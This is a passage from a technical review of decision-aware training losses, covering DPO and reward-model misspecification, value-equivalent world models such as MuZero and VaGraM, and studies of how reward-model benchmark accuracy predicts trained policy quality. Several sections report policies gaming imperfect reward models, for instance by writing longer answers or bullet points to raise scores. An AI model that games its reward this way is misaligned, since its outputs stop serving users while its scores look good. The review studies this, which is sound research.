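As with inconsistent preferences, the fit also depends on which pairs people compare. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes DPO's implicit reward as a KL fit that weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. If comparisons of A with C were nine times as common as comparisons of A with B, the inferred lead would be 2.5 and the result 0.71. Drawing new pairs from the current policy would not help, because B and C would still appear equally often. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO, which draws such pairs during training, cannot always close the gap when only the policy class is limited.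 When the policy and reward classes are limited in the same way, online DPO can beat both two-stage training and offline DPO. If both classes are limited and one is strictly larger, either two-stage training or offline DPO can perform better.

With finite data, two-stage training can have an advantage even if both classes contain the truth. In Shi and colleagues' example, the policy writes two tokens, and the reward of the first depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, but DPO's policy can't because its probabilities for the first token must also account for the expected reward of the second. They prove that DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, while a practical sparse method for the reward model achieves about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The sparse method's rate is better only when $n$ is below roughly $d^2/(k\log d)$, or about 14,000 comparisons for $d=1{,}000$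 and $k=10$, ignoring constants. A sparse method that is much harder to compute achieves about $k\log d/n$, so it keeps its advantage at any sample size.

Shi and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using another model in place of the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. The results matched the theory when they weakened only one of the two. When they weakened both, the two methods did not perform equally well, which the paper attributes to an especially weak reward model. On training sets of 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model also needed less data than DPO's implicit one. The experiments are small, but they support the view that model capacity matters in practice.

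### Are reward models misspecified?

A reward model can be wrong in the network that produces the scores or in the Bradley-Terry formula that turns them into preference probabilities.

The reward model's limited capacity is a problem that larger networks should reduce. Shi and colleagues cite InstructGPT, which paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. They also argue that the policy is usually the more limited of the two, since its token probabilities have to reflect the value of every possible continuation, while the reward model only scores finished text.

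The Bradley-Terry formula can fail even if the network is perfect, because no set of scores can produce some win rates. Disagreement between annotators is enough to cause this. Suppose half of them follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards of 6, 3 and 0 for three responses, and the other half choose at random. Overall, annotators prefer the first response to the second 73% of the time, the second to the third 73% of the time, and the first to the third 75% of the time. Every annotator is consistent with the model, yet the first two figures imply a reward gap of 1.95 between the first response and the third, while the last figure implies 1.09. Intransitive preferences cause a more severe version of the same problem.

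A single score can represent any fixed trade-off between, say, helpfulness and caution, even one that changes from prompt to prompt. Having to combine several aims into one scalar is therefore a weaker reason to prefer a decision-aware loss than it may seem. A single score fails when the trade-off depends on something missing from the reward model's input, such as who is judging, and then the problem is again disagreement among judges.

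A larger network can reduce errors caused by limited capacity, but it cannot make inconsistent win rates fit one set of scores. More data reduces the sampling error but leaves the misspecification unchanged. According to Lan and colleagues' analysis, this moves the problem towards the regime where a decision-aware loss beats maximum likelihood. Enlarging the reward model and the dataset together may therefore weaken or strengthen the case for a decision-aware loss, depending on which source of error dominates.

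Reward models seem very likely to be misspecified to some degree, because annotators disagree. It is much less clear that the error from misspecification outweighs the sampling error in a network with billions of parameters trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. The theorems cannot settle this because they assume no more parameters than the decision has dimensions and a unique best parameter setting, whereas many settings of a large network give identical scores.

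A direct test would be to collect many labels for each pair among three responses and check whether the implied gaps add up, which they don't in the example above. A dataset with one label per pair is not enough for this test.

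## Experiments with decision-aware world models

Theory predicts that a decision-aware loss helps most when a model cannot represent the truth. It is hard to tell how misspecified a reward model is, but researchers can misspecify a world model on purpose by making its network too small for the task or adding irrelevant dimensions to the state. They can then compare the policies that result from different losses.

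### When the model is too small

In 2020, Grimm and colleagues compared a model trained by maximum likelihood with one trained on the value-equivalence loss. They used three small tasks, Cartpole, Catch and Four Rooms. In Catch the agent moves a paddle to meet a falling ball, and in Four Rooms it finds its way through a grid divided into rooms. They recorded transitions from a policy that acts at random and fitted both models to them. They then trained a policy with each model and measured each policy's return in the real environment. Both models learned the rewards in the same way, so only the loss for the transitions differed.

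To limit capacity in Catch and Four Rooms, they wrote the transition matrix as a product of two thin matrices:

$$\tilde P=DK,\qquad D\in\mathbb R^{|S|\times k},\quad K\in\mathbb R^{k\times|S|},\quad k<|S|$$

Every prediction is then a mixture of the same $k$ patterns. With 100 states and $k=10$, the model uses 2,000 numbers to represent 10,000 transition probabilities. Over 30 runs, the value-equivalent models produced better policies in every setting, with the largest advantage under the tightest limits. The result was similar in Cartpole, where both the models and the value functions were neural networks.

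In some of the experiments, the value-equivalence loss used a set of functions $\mathcal V$ made up of the true value functions of randomly generated policies, which a learning agent would not have. But its advantage persisted when Grimm and colleagues instead used features of the agent's own value function or randomly generated neural networks. A more serious limitation is that they fitted each model to one fixed dataset, whereas in a full training loop both the data and the value function keep changing. The experiments with transition matrices also don't show what happens when capacity is ample, because $k$ was always below the number of states.

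In 2022 Voelcker and colleagues tested how VaGraM, which weights the squared error in each coordinate by the gradient of the value function, handles changing value functions and larger models. In their first experiment, on a simulated pendulum, they fitted models in turn to successive value functions saved from a separate training run, with eight initialisations for each loss. When the model was linear, and so too simple for the task, the original value-aware loss gave the lowest error in predicted value, and VaGraM did much better than ordinary squared error. With a hidden layer of 16 neurons, VaGraM and squared error converged to nearly the same solution. The original loss fitted the first value function but diverged when that function changed, because the model's predictions had settled on states that the pendulum can't reach.

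The main test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and MBPO, an algorithm that trains a policy on short simulated trajectories. Only the world model's loss changed between experiments, and each experiment was repeated 16 times.

| Condition | Maximum likelihood | VaGraM |
|---|---|---|
| Large networks, normal state | Return of about 3,200 | Return of about 3,200 |
| Smallest networks (two layers of 64 neurons) | Fails to keep the robot upright even briefly | Keeps almost all of its return |
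| 5 distracting dimensions | Close to the normal return | Close to the normal return |
| 15 distracting dimensions | Much lower return | Lower return, but well above maximum likelihood |
| 20 distracting dimensions | No consistent balance | No consistent balance |

The distracting dimensions changed in complicated ways but had no effect on the robot or its reward. A model trained with maximum likelihood uses capacity to predict them, whereas one trained with VaGraM learns to ignore them as the value function's gradient in those directions shrinks. VaGraM stopped working with 20 distracting dimensions. Voelcker and colleagues think the value function had too little data to tell the relevant dimensions from the irrelevant ones. If so, a decision-aware loss can fail because of errors in the value function that supplies its weights.

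With large networks, VaGraM lost its advantage and matched maximum likelihood on the standard benchmark as well, which is consistent with the theory.

### What a value-aware loss adds to prediction

MuZero and IterVAML use closely related losses, but by 2023 MuZero had performed very well while IterVAML had a reputation for instability. Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023), in *λ-models*, suspected that the architecture explained the difference. MuZero predicts hidden states in a learned latent space, while earlier experiments with IterVAML had predicted the raw state.

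The team gave both losses the same latent architecture and compared them with a baseline that had no value-aware loss. The baseline learned by self-prediction, which trains the model $f$ to predict the encoding $\phi$ of the next state:

$$\big\|f(\phi(s),a)-\phi(s')\big\|^2$$

The two value-aware versions also included this term, and all three versions learned to predict rewards. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding a value-aware loss to prediction, not of replacing prediction with it.

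The tasks were to make a simulated two-legged walker, a quadruped and a humanoid run, with the humanoid by far the hardest of the three. Across eight random seeds, all the losses did better with an explicit latent space, and IterVAML became stable. Much of MuZero's earlier lead over IterVAML therefore seems to have come from MuZero's architecture. The value-aware losses decisively outperformed self-prediction only on the humanoid.

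Voelcker and colleagues attribute this to limited network capacity, since their networks would struggle to model the humanoid's full state. Tests with smaller networks on the two easier tasks support this explanation. The MuZero loss had a steady advantage over the baseline in these tests, and IterVAML also beat the baseline, though its returns were unstable. With the smaller networks, no loss did better than random actions on the humanoid. A more direct test would enlarge the networks to see whether the advantage on the humanoid disappears.

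The paper concludes that a value-aware loss is "always preferable" in deterministic environments. Its experiments cover only three tasks, which is weak evidence for "always", although the loss did no harm on any of them.

Two further experiments show how much the results depend on the rest of the algorithm. When the team added strong noise to the humanoid's actions, the MuZero version fell to the level of the baseline, while the IterVAML version declined less. Their theory predicts this, because MuZero's way of learning values is biased in stochastic environments. But the two versions learn both the value function and the model differently, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the model's loss. In the second experiment, the team used the world model only to estimate values, and no longer to compute policy gradients. Returns fell on every task with every loss, and IterVAML's return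 on the humanoid fell most.

In 2025 Voelcker and colleagues tested their correction for the bias that makes sampled value-aware losses favour models with too little randomness. Their first tests used 1,000 small, randomly generated decision processes and models of limited rank. They kept the policy fixed, supplied the true rewards and measured only the error in the estimated values. The correction brought no benefit in nearly deterministic environments. In more random ones, the corrected IterVAML loss reliably gave the lowest error, below both its uncorrected version and a model fitted by KL divergence. The MuZero-style loss did poorly even in nearly deterministic environments, because the models started out highly random and the bias depends on the model's randomness, not the environment's.

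The second set of experiments covered three humanoid and four dog tasks, with at least 20 seeds per task. Correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved returns on the humanoid tasks but made less difference on the dog tasks. Correcting the IterVAML-style loss had a smaller effect, plausibly because that loss trains only the model, whereas the uncorrected MuZero loss damages both the model and the value function.

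These experiments give mixed evidence on whether a world model should be stochastic. Stochastic models did better on the dog tasks even though the simulator is deterministic, perhaps because randomness in the model makes it harder for the value function to exploit the model's errors. On the humanoid tasks, deterministic models with the IterVAML-style loss did best overall.

The paper also reports that the IterVAML loss was stable without self-prediction but needed it to make any progress on the humanoid tasks. In these agents, the decision-aware loss supplements a prediction loss. One likely reason is that the value function is still poor early in training, so a loss built on it provides little guidance, while the next state is always available as a target.

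### Larger agents and the Dreamer line

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes how MuZero took most of its structure from AlphaZero. AlphaZero searches with the true rules of the game, while MuZero searches with a learned model, and MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi. A value-equivalent model can therefore be good enough to replace the rules, at least within this kind of search. The comparison doesn't show that a model trained in another way would have done worse.

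The main alternatives to decision-aware models are the Dreamer agents, whose world models learn to reconstruct what the agent sees. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, which uses the same settings across very different tasks. Its model compresses each observation and learns to predict future compressed states and rewards. Dreamer then trains a policy on trajectories that the model generates. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), the reconstruction loss makes the model's hidden state encode all the information in the image, whether or not it matters for the task.

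Agents with value-based losses have often performed better in direct comparisons. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) presents a descendant of MuZero that beat DreamerV3 by a wide margin when agents had only 50,000 to 200,000 interactions to learn from. *TD-MPC2* (2023) reports a large lead over strong baselines on 104 continuous control tasks, using the same hyperparameters for every task, but its method was only comparable to the best existing methods on ten tasks with image inputs.

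TD-MPC2 remains a common starting point in late 2026. *VIGOR* (2026) again found that it outperformed the Dreamer agents on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated control tasks, and built a new agent on it. *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* (2026) takes TD-MPC2 models trained on 70 tasks and adapts them to ten more. Newt, a successor to TD-MPC2, trains one model on hundreds of tasks and also gives it language as input.

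Comparing whole agents can't show how much of this success is due to the loss, because the agents differ in other ways too. *VIGOR* points out that the two families choose actions differently. Dreamer acts with a trained policy, while TD-MPC2 replans at every step, guided by learned values. EfficientZero V2 also relies on search. TD-MPC2's loss also mixes objectives, training the model to predict the next latent state as well as rewards and values. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts Newt with MR.Q, an agent that does not use its model to plan or to simulate trajectories for control, and, as its title suggests, credits the representation for multitask learning.

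Experiments that change the loss within one agent are more informative. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) did this for DreamerV2 by blocking one training signal at a time from the model's representation. The agent relied heavily on the image-reconstruction signal. Without the reward-prediction signal, it did better on 15 Atari games, worse on 22 and equally well on 18. Task information thus added little once the model had learned to reconstruct the screen. But predicting the immediate reward is a weak form of decision-awareness because it leaves out an action's later consequences.

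*MuDreamer* made the opposite change, removing reconstruction from DreamerV3 and training the model to predict values and the action that led to the current state. According to *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), MuDreamer performed about as well as Dreamer on Atari and the DeepMind Control Suite, and better when the tasks had natural video-like backgrounds. This is probably the best evidence of how the loss affects a large agent, and it matches the Hopper experiments, in that performance is usually similar and improves when much of the observation is irrelevant. The cause of the improvement is uncertain, because predicting actions is not a value-aware objective and may account for part of it.

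### MuZero's model on unfamiliar policies

The MuZero loss limits the value-equivalence error only for the current policy, but planning means looking for a better one. Jinke He and colleagues tested how well the model evaluates behaviour the agent has not yet tried. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout.

Their measure is the error in the predicted return of a sequence of $h$ actions:

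$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k\hat r_{t+k}\right|$$

where $r$ is the reward that the environment gives and $\hat r$ the reward that the model predicts. For a policy, they average the signed difference over the sequences that it would choose and then take the absolute value.

The first test used the easiest case, the policy that collects the agent's training data. The error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the longest horizons used in training, which were ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy whose data it was trained on.

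Next, they evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two tasks. In all three environments, the less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. This effect seemed to strengthen with further training, perhaps because the agent's behaviour became more predictable and its data less varied.

Many of those sequences would be foolish for any agent, so He and colleagues also tested policies worth finding. They took a model from one point in training and used it to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. If a model does not assign a high value to a good policy, searching more deeply with that model will not help to find the policy.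 The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

MuZero nevertheless plays better with search than without it. The explanation lies partly in how it searches. The policy network that imitates earlier searches, called the policy prior, also guides new ones. At each point in the search tree, MuZero explores the action with the highest value of

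$$Q(z,a)+c\,\pi_\theta(a\mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the estimated value of action $a$ in hidden state $z$, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried each action, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy prior and $c$ is about 1.25. The second term is a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried, and it is proportional to their prior probability. After 50 trials at one point in the tree, an untried action has a bonus of 0.09 if its prior probability is 0.01, or 2.2 if the prior is uniform over four actions.

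He et al. ran the search with MuZero's prior and with a uniform prior, and they call the second version free search. They tested both versions with the learned model and with the true one. They also replaced the value network at the ends of the search tree with random simulated play, so the result would depend on the model and not on separately learned values. Free search with the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than with the true model. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

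With MuZero's prior and enough simulations, search in the learned model did better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the improvement was small compared with what the true model allowed. In Breakout, it never beat the prior. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the prior also helped search more in the learned model than in the true one, and extra simulations did not quickly close the gap between search with and without the prior. This suggests that the prior did more than save time, since otherwise the gap should have shrunk as the search grew.

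Results from Cart Pole early in training support this reading. When the prior guided the search, the search stayed closer to the agent's usual choices, and the model's errors on the simulated trajectories were smaller. So the prior hides the model's weakness by keeping the search away from actions the model is wrong about, much as a KL penalty keeps a language model near its reference policy. The prior also limits how much the search can improve on it.

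In the free-search test, simulated play ran for up to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout, but the models had trained on sequences of at most ten steps. Some of the failure may therefore come from the length of the simulations rather than from unfamiliar actions. The earlier tests avoid this problem because they stay within ten steps.

The study has no comparison model trained by likelihood or reconstruction, so it can't show that the value-equivalent loss causes the weakness. Any model fitted to one policy's data may be inaccurate for other policies. He et al. suspect that losses with richer targets would generalise better when data are scarce, but they did not test this. The study used the original MuZero loss, which lacks the self-prediction term that many later agents use.

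They speculate that the model may help mainly by giving the policy and value networks a better representation, and that planning itself may add little. They cite Hamrick and colleagues, who found that in most domains a trained MuZero agent played about as well with its policy network alone as with search, possibly because the policy network had already learned to choose the actions that search would find.

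### How much better accuracy can help

Other agents also earn high rewards with inaccurate models. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) compared DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three simple control tasks, with four seeds per condition. LeWM learns only to predict its own latent states, without rewards, and a planner is added afterwards. The study measured how well a simulated latent trajectory matches the encodings of what really happens. A score of 100% means perfect prediction, and 0% means no better than always predicting the average.

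With image inputs, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 solved tasks despite low accuracy. On CartPole, TD-MPC2 was only 30% accurate after ten steps. Giving it the true velocities raised its accuracy to 81% but hardly changed its reward. LeWM was 97% accurate on the same task from images, yet earned a reward of only 151 out of a possible total of about 1,000. In a TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 tasks, accuracy and reward were uncorrelated across the tasks (−0.11).

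To find out what made up for the inaccuracy, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy networks and planned with its latent model alone. Models trained on the true physical state still scored about 900 on the two swing-up tasks if the planner looked far enough ahead. Models trained on images scored only about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole. The complete agent plans just three steps ahead and uses its value network to estimate the rewards after that, so it seldom depends on the model's inaccurate long-range predictions.

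This doesn't refute value equivalence, because a value-equivalent model doesn't have to predict its full latent state. The planning test also scored each plan by decoding physical quantities such as the pole's angle, which such a model may not need to preserve. DreamerV3 also combined high reward with poor prediction, so the gap between the two isn't unique to value-based losses.

Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2024), in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods*, asked the question from the other side. Instead of comparing imperfect models, they gave the agent the simulator itself as its model. The result is an upper limit on what better predictions could achieve in the algorithms they studied. These use the model to simulate $H$ steps and then rely on the value function:

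$$Q^H(s_0,a_0)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_t+\gamma^H V(s_H)$$

(The version they used also rewards randomness in the policy.) The algorithm can use this estimate as a target for training the value function, or differentiate through it to improve the policy.

On five continuous control tasks with nine seeds each, a perfect model improved final performance by at most about 20% over a learned one, and only when the algorithm used it to train the value function. When the algorithm differentiated through the model, the perfect model did not improve final performance, and long simulations often made learning collapse. Performance peaked with simulations of five steps or fewer even with the perfect model, so accumulated prediction errors can't explain why longer simulations failed to help. On four simplified Atari games, the perfect model gave no benefit.

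The average target hardly changed with $H$, which means that the value function was already about right on average and simulation had little left to correct. This may explain the result. Palenicek and colleagues also tested whether the targets' growing variance was the cause by switching to a deterministic policy and, separately, averaging over many simulations, but the pattern stayed the same. Retrace, a method that uses stored real experience and no model, performed about as well as the learned model and ran up to 15 times faster.

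If a perfect model adds at most 20%, a better loss can't add much more through accuracy alone. But this limit applies to tasks on which the learned model was already good. The λ-models experiments used their models in a similar way and still found a clear gain on the humanoid, a harder task than any of the five. Palenicek and colleagues also left out algorithms that treat simulated transitions as real data, because a perfect model obviously helps there. One of these is MBPO, the algorithm VaGraM used to achieve its gains. Finally, testing a simulator that predicts the raw state doesn't measure what a loss contributes by shaping the latent representation. If He and colleagues are right about MuZero, that contribution may matter more than the accuracy of the predictions.

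## Observational studies: reward-model scores and the policies trained on them

Researchers who study world models can change the loss and keep the rest of the agent fixed. Much of the evidence about reward models instead comes from comparing reward models that differ in several ways at once. Researchers use each one to train a policy or select responses, then check whether the models with higher benchmark scores lead to better policies. These studies can show how much ranking accuracy leaves out, but they can't show that another training loss would have captured it.

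### Accuracy and regret

In an early study of this kind, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each model in turn stood in for the true reward while the other nine acted as imperfect reward models, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they measured how much of the possible gain in true reward the policy achieved:

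$$\frac{J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the expected true reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\hat\pi$ is the policy optimised against the imperfect reward model, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimised in the same way against the true reward. RewardBench was then the most widely used benchmark for reward models. The rank correlation between accuracy on its response pairs and the achieved share of the gain was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce policies of quite different quality.

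Wen and colleagues also worked out what one should see if a reward model's score were simply the true reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed around zero, with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_z^2$, a response with score $s$ has an expected true reward of $d\,s$, where

$$d=\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_z^2}=\sin^2\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\big)$$

and $a$ is the ranking accuracy. At 75% accuracy, half of any gain in the score is real. At 85%, it is about 79%. Accuracy would then be all that anyone needed to know, and the true reward would never fall, however hard the optimiser pushed.

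The best-of-$n$ results looked roughly like this with one choice of true reward. With another, the true reward clearly declined under nearly all the reward models as selection became stronger. Independent noise can't produce such a decline, which requires errors that become more common among the highest-scoring responses.

### Best-of-n and PPO give opposite answers

The largest study so far is *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, which reduces the risk that a reward model was trained on them or that they overlap with the tests used to judge the policy.

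Malik and colleagues first used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had not yet had preference training. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the chosen responses' average performance on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. *RM-Bench* (2024) had reported a similar relation for code and mathematics. The correlation may be lower for stronger language models. When Malik and colleagues tried several, too many of the 16 responses were correct for the choice of reward model to matter much.

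They then trained the same language model with PPO against 17 reward models. Its average score on nine tests was 54.1 before training.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own model family, trained on similar prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Two from the same family, trained on other prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |
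| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |
| Three trained on flipped labels | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 |

The last two columns average different sets of tests, so their levels are not comparable. Over all 17 models, these scores give a correlation of 0.72 between the benchmark and the PPO results, but this depends entirely on the three models trained on flipped labels, which nobody would use. Without them, the correlation is −0.72. For the same 14 models, the correlation between the benchmark and best-of-16 is 0.66. Of these 14, the model with the highest benchmark score was the best choice for best-of-16 and the worst for PPO.

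The nine models in the first row, by contrast, differ by 19 points in benchmark score, but the policies trained on them differ by only 1.2. Beyond a modest level of accuracy, higher accuracy made no visible difference to the policies PPO produced.

Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the policy should come from the same lineage. They also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model, though they don't show that this causes the failures. A difference in scale could also be the cause. If the Llama-based models' scores had a wider or narrower spread than the others', the same KL penalty would have been too weak or too strong for them. Malik and colleagues repeated those runs with a penalty coefficient of 0.0325 instead of 0.05 and the gap remained, but a 1.5-fold change would correct only a small difference in scale.

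The four other benchmark scores that the paper reports show the same split between best-of-$n$ and PPO, so switching to one of them would not have helped. Across the 17 models, they correlate with RewardBench 2 at 0.89 to 0.97. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found a negative correlation between the RewardBench scores of top reward models and RLHF results.

### Equal accuracy, different policies

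Some newer reward models, called generative, write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies on three benchmarks differ by at most 0.6 points, by using each to train Qwen3-8B as the policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B also kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

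The written reasoning suggests why. A model may correctly choose the more sympathetic of two replies to an upset user, but choose it because it has bullet points. A policy trained on the model's verdicts can then learn to write bullet points. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare the reasoning behind each verdict with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, RRM-32B's reasoning did not match the reference for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

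They therefore propose a stricter measure, the F-Score, which counts a verdict as correct only if both the label and the reasoning are right. Across benchmarks, its correlation with the average performance of the trained policies was 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for label accuracy.

These figures appear to rest on seven reward models, and the contrast between them depends heavily on RRM-32B. Among the other six, whose results the paper lists in full, the correlation is 0.65 to 0.81 for label accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the F-Score. Lai and colleagues also trained the two models with the highest F-Scores, using a reward much like the F-Score itself. The correlation may therefore partly reflect the success of their training method, and it could be lower for reward models that other people built. The comparison of RRM-32B with Qwen3-14B is probably better evidence. Although it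 is only one pair, it shows that two reward models with equal accuracy on three benchmarks can differ enough that one ruins a training run.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a report on NVIDIA's reasoning models, compares reward models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters from one model family. RewardBench scores rose with size, from 92.0 to 95.2. The team used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, then tested the policies on Arena-Hard, where a language model judges answers to difficult user requests. The policy trained against the largest reward model had the best Arena-Hard score after correction for style, and its accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 3% higher than that of the policy trained against the smallest. Results on code hardly differed.

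The policy trained on the 7-billion-parameter reward model looked much better without the style correction than with it, because it had raised its reward largely by writing longer answers. Response length stayed far more stable under the largest reward model. Wang and colleagues found that a low RewardBench score usually meant a poor policy, but the highest score did not guarantee the best one. They suspect that the benchmark is saturated. The 3-point rise is not negligible, since it means 40% fewer errors, but the number of errors doesn't show whether a policy can exploit those that remain.

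### The case for measuring accuracy in the right place

One defense of accuracy is that these studies measured it on the wrong examples. The best support comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. They built CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 prompts about the customs, values and idioms of ten cultures, and compared it with M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench into other languages. They trained the Tulu model with GRPO against 17 reward models and tested the policies on three sets of culture-specific questions. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the results ($r^2>0.6$), while M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10%. The contrast was similar for best-of-16 selection with 20 reward models.

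Both benchmarks measure accuracy, so the difference must come from what they contain. CARB is close to the final tests in subject, and perhaps in the preferences it reflects, since GPT-4o helped write its prompts and graded two of the three tests. But the correlation was strong even though the 17 reward models had various base models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a mismatch in lineage always makes a benchmark a poor predictor.

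*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) gives a more general reason to doubt all-purpose benchmarks. A reward model has to encode its developer's rules, such as which requests to refuse, and those rules vary between organisations, so a response that one company labels correct may be an error for another. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also recommends evaluations that match the intended use.

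The quality of the test responses matters as well as the subject. Wen and colleagues sorted responses by true reward and found that accuracy predicted PPO results best on pairs of a top and a middling response. For best-of-$n$, accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor response was the better predictor. They attribute this to PPO pushing the policy further, so that it soon produces mostly good responses and the reward model must distinguish the best from the merely good. This fits the theory for KL-regularised training, in which only errors that vary over the optimal policy's likely responses matter. Choosing test pairs in this way is a mild form of decision-aware evaluation, even if the training loss stays the same.

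It did not seem to matter which language model wrote the responses. Taking them all from the model about to be optimised raised the correlation for PPO only from 0.61 to 0.65, and lowered it for best-of-$n$. Ranking five responses per prompt instead of two also helped only slightly.

Matching the prompts helped less in predicting PPO results than best-of-$n$ results. Reward-model accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-$n$ results on mathematics, but only 0.15 with PPO results. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO training. If so, a test on one subject alone cannot fully predict PPO results on that subject.

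All these studies measure accuracy on fixed sets of responses. A fairer test of the defence would use responses that the policy produces late in training. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, recorded how two reward models judged mathematics answers while each was being used to train a policy. One model ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more often at every level of difficulty, and its stated probabilities were about twice as well calibrated. But there was only partial evidence that it trained a better policy.

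### Confounds

| Study | Reward models | Policy and optimiser | Outcome | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Llama 3 8B Instruct; best-of-$n$, PPO | Share of the possible gain in simulated true reward | 0.75 for best-of-$n$, 0.61 for PPO |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Tulu 3 8B SFT; best-of-16 | Average of seven tests | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | Tulu 3 8B SFT; PPO | Average of nine tests | 0.72, or −0.72 without the three flipped-label models |
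| Zhang and colleagues | 17 | Tulu 3 8B SFT; GRPO | Three cultural tests | Above 0.77 for CARB, below 0.32 for M-RewardBench |
| Lai and colleagues | Apparently 7 | Qwen3-8B; RLHF | Average of eight tests | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 | AceReason-Nemotron 7B; GRPO | Arena-Hard, mathematics, code | Not reported |

Except for the best-of-16 study, which has 113 reward models, these studies compare only a few models. With seven reward models, an observed correlation of 0.37 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9. The models within a study are also not independent. Several of the 17 in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment share a base model and a dataset and differ only in learning rate or number of passes through the data. Wang and colleagues' four models differ in size, so the effect of accuracy can't be separated from the effects of everything else that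 improves with size.

Wen and colleagues avoid some of these problems by simulating the true reward, but the simulation creates others. All ten of their models come from one base model, so any bias they share counts as part of the true reward. They also flip labels at random, which adds mostly random errors, whereas real preference data contain systematic ones, such as a preference for long answers. Both problems probably make accuracy look more informative than it is in practice.

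Normalisation is easier to overlook. The version of GRPO in Nemotron-Cascade takes the scores of the responses to a prompt, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and so do scores of 20, 10 and 0. Errors of scale therefore do no harm when there is no KL penalty, as in the team's main recipe, but they can do a great deal of harm in PPO with a fixed KL penalty. The same reward model might therefore look good in one study and poor in another.

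If the reward model and the judge in the final test both favour longer answers, a policy that has only become wordier appears to have improved. Wang and colleagues could detect this only because they reported Arena-Hard scores with and without a correction for style.

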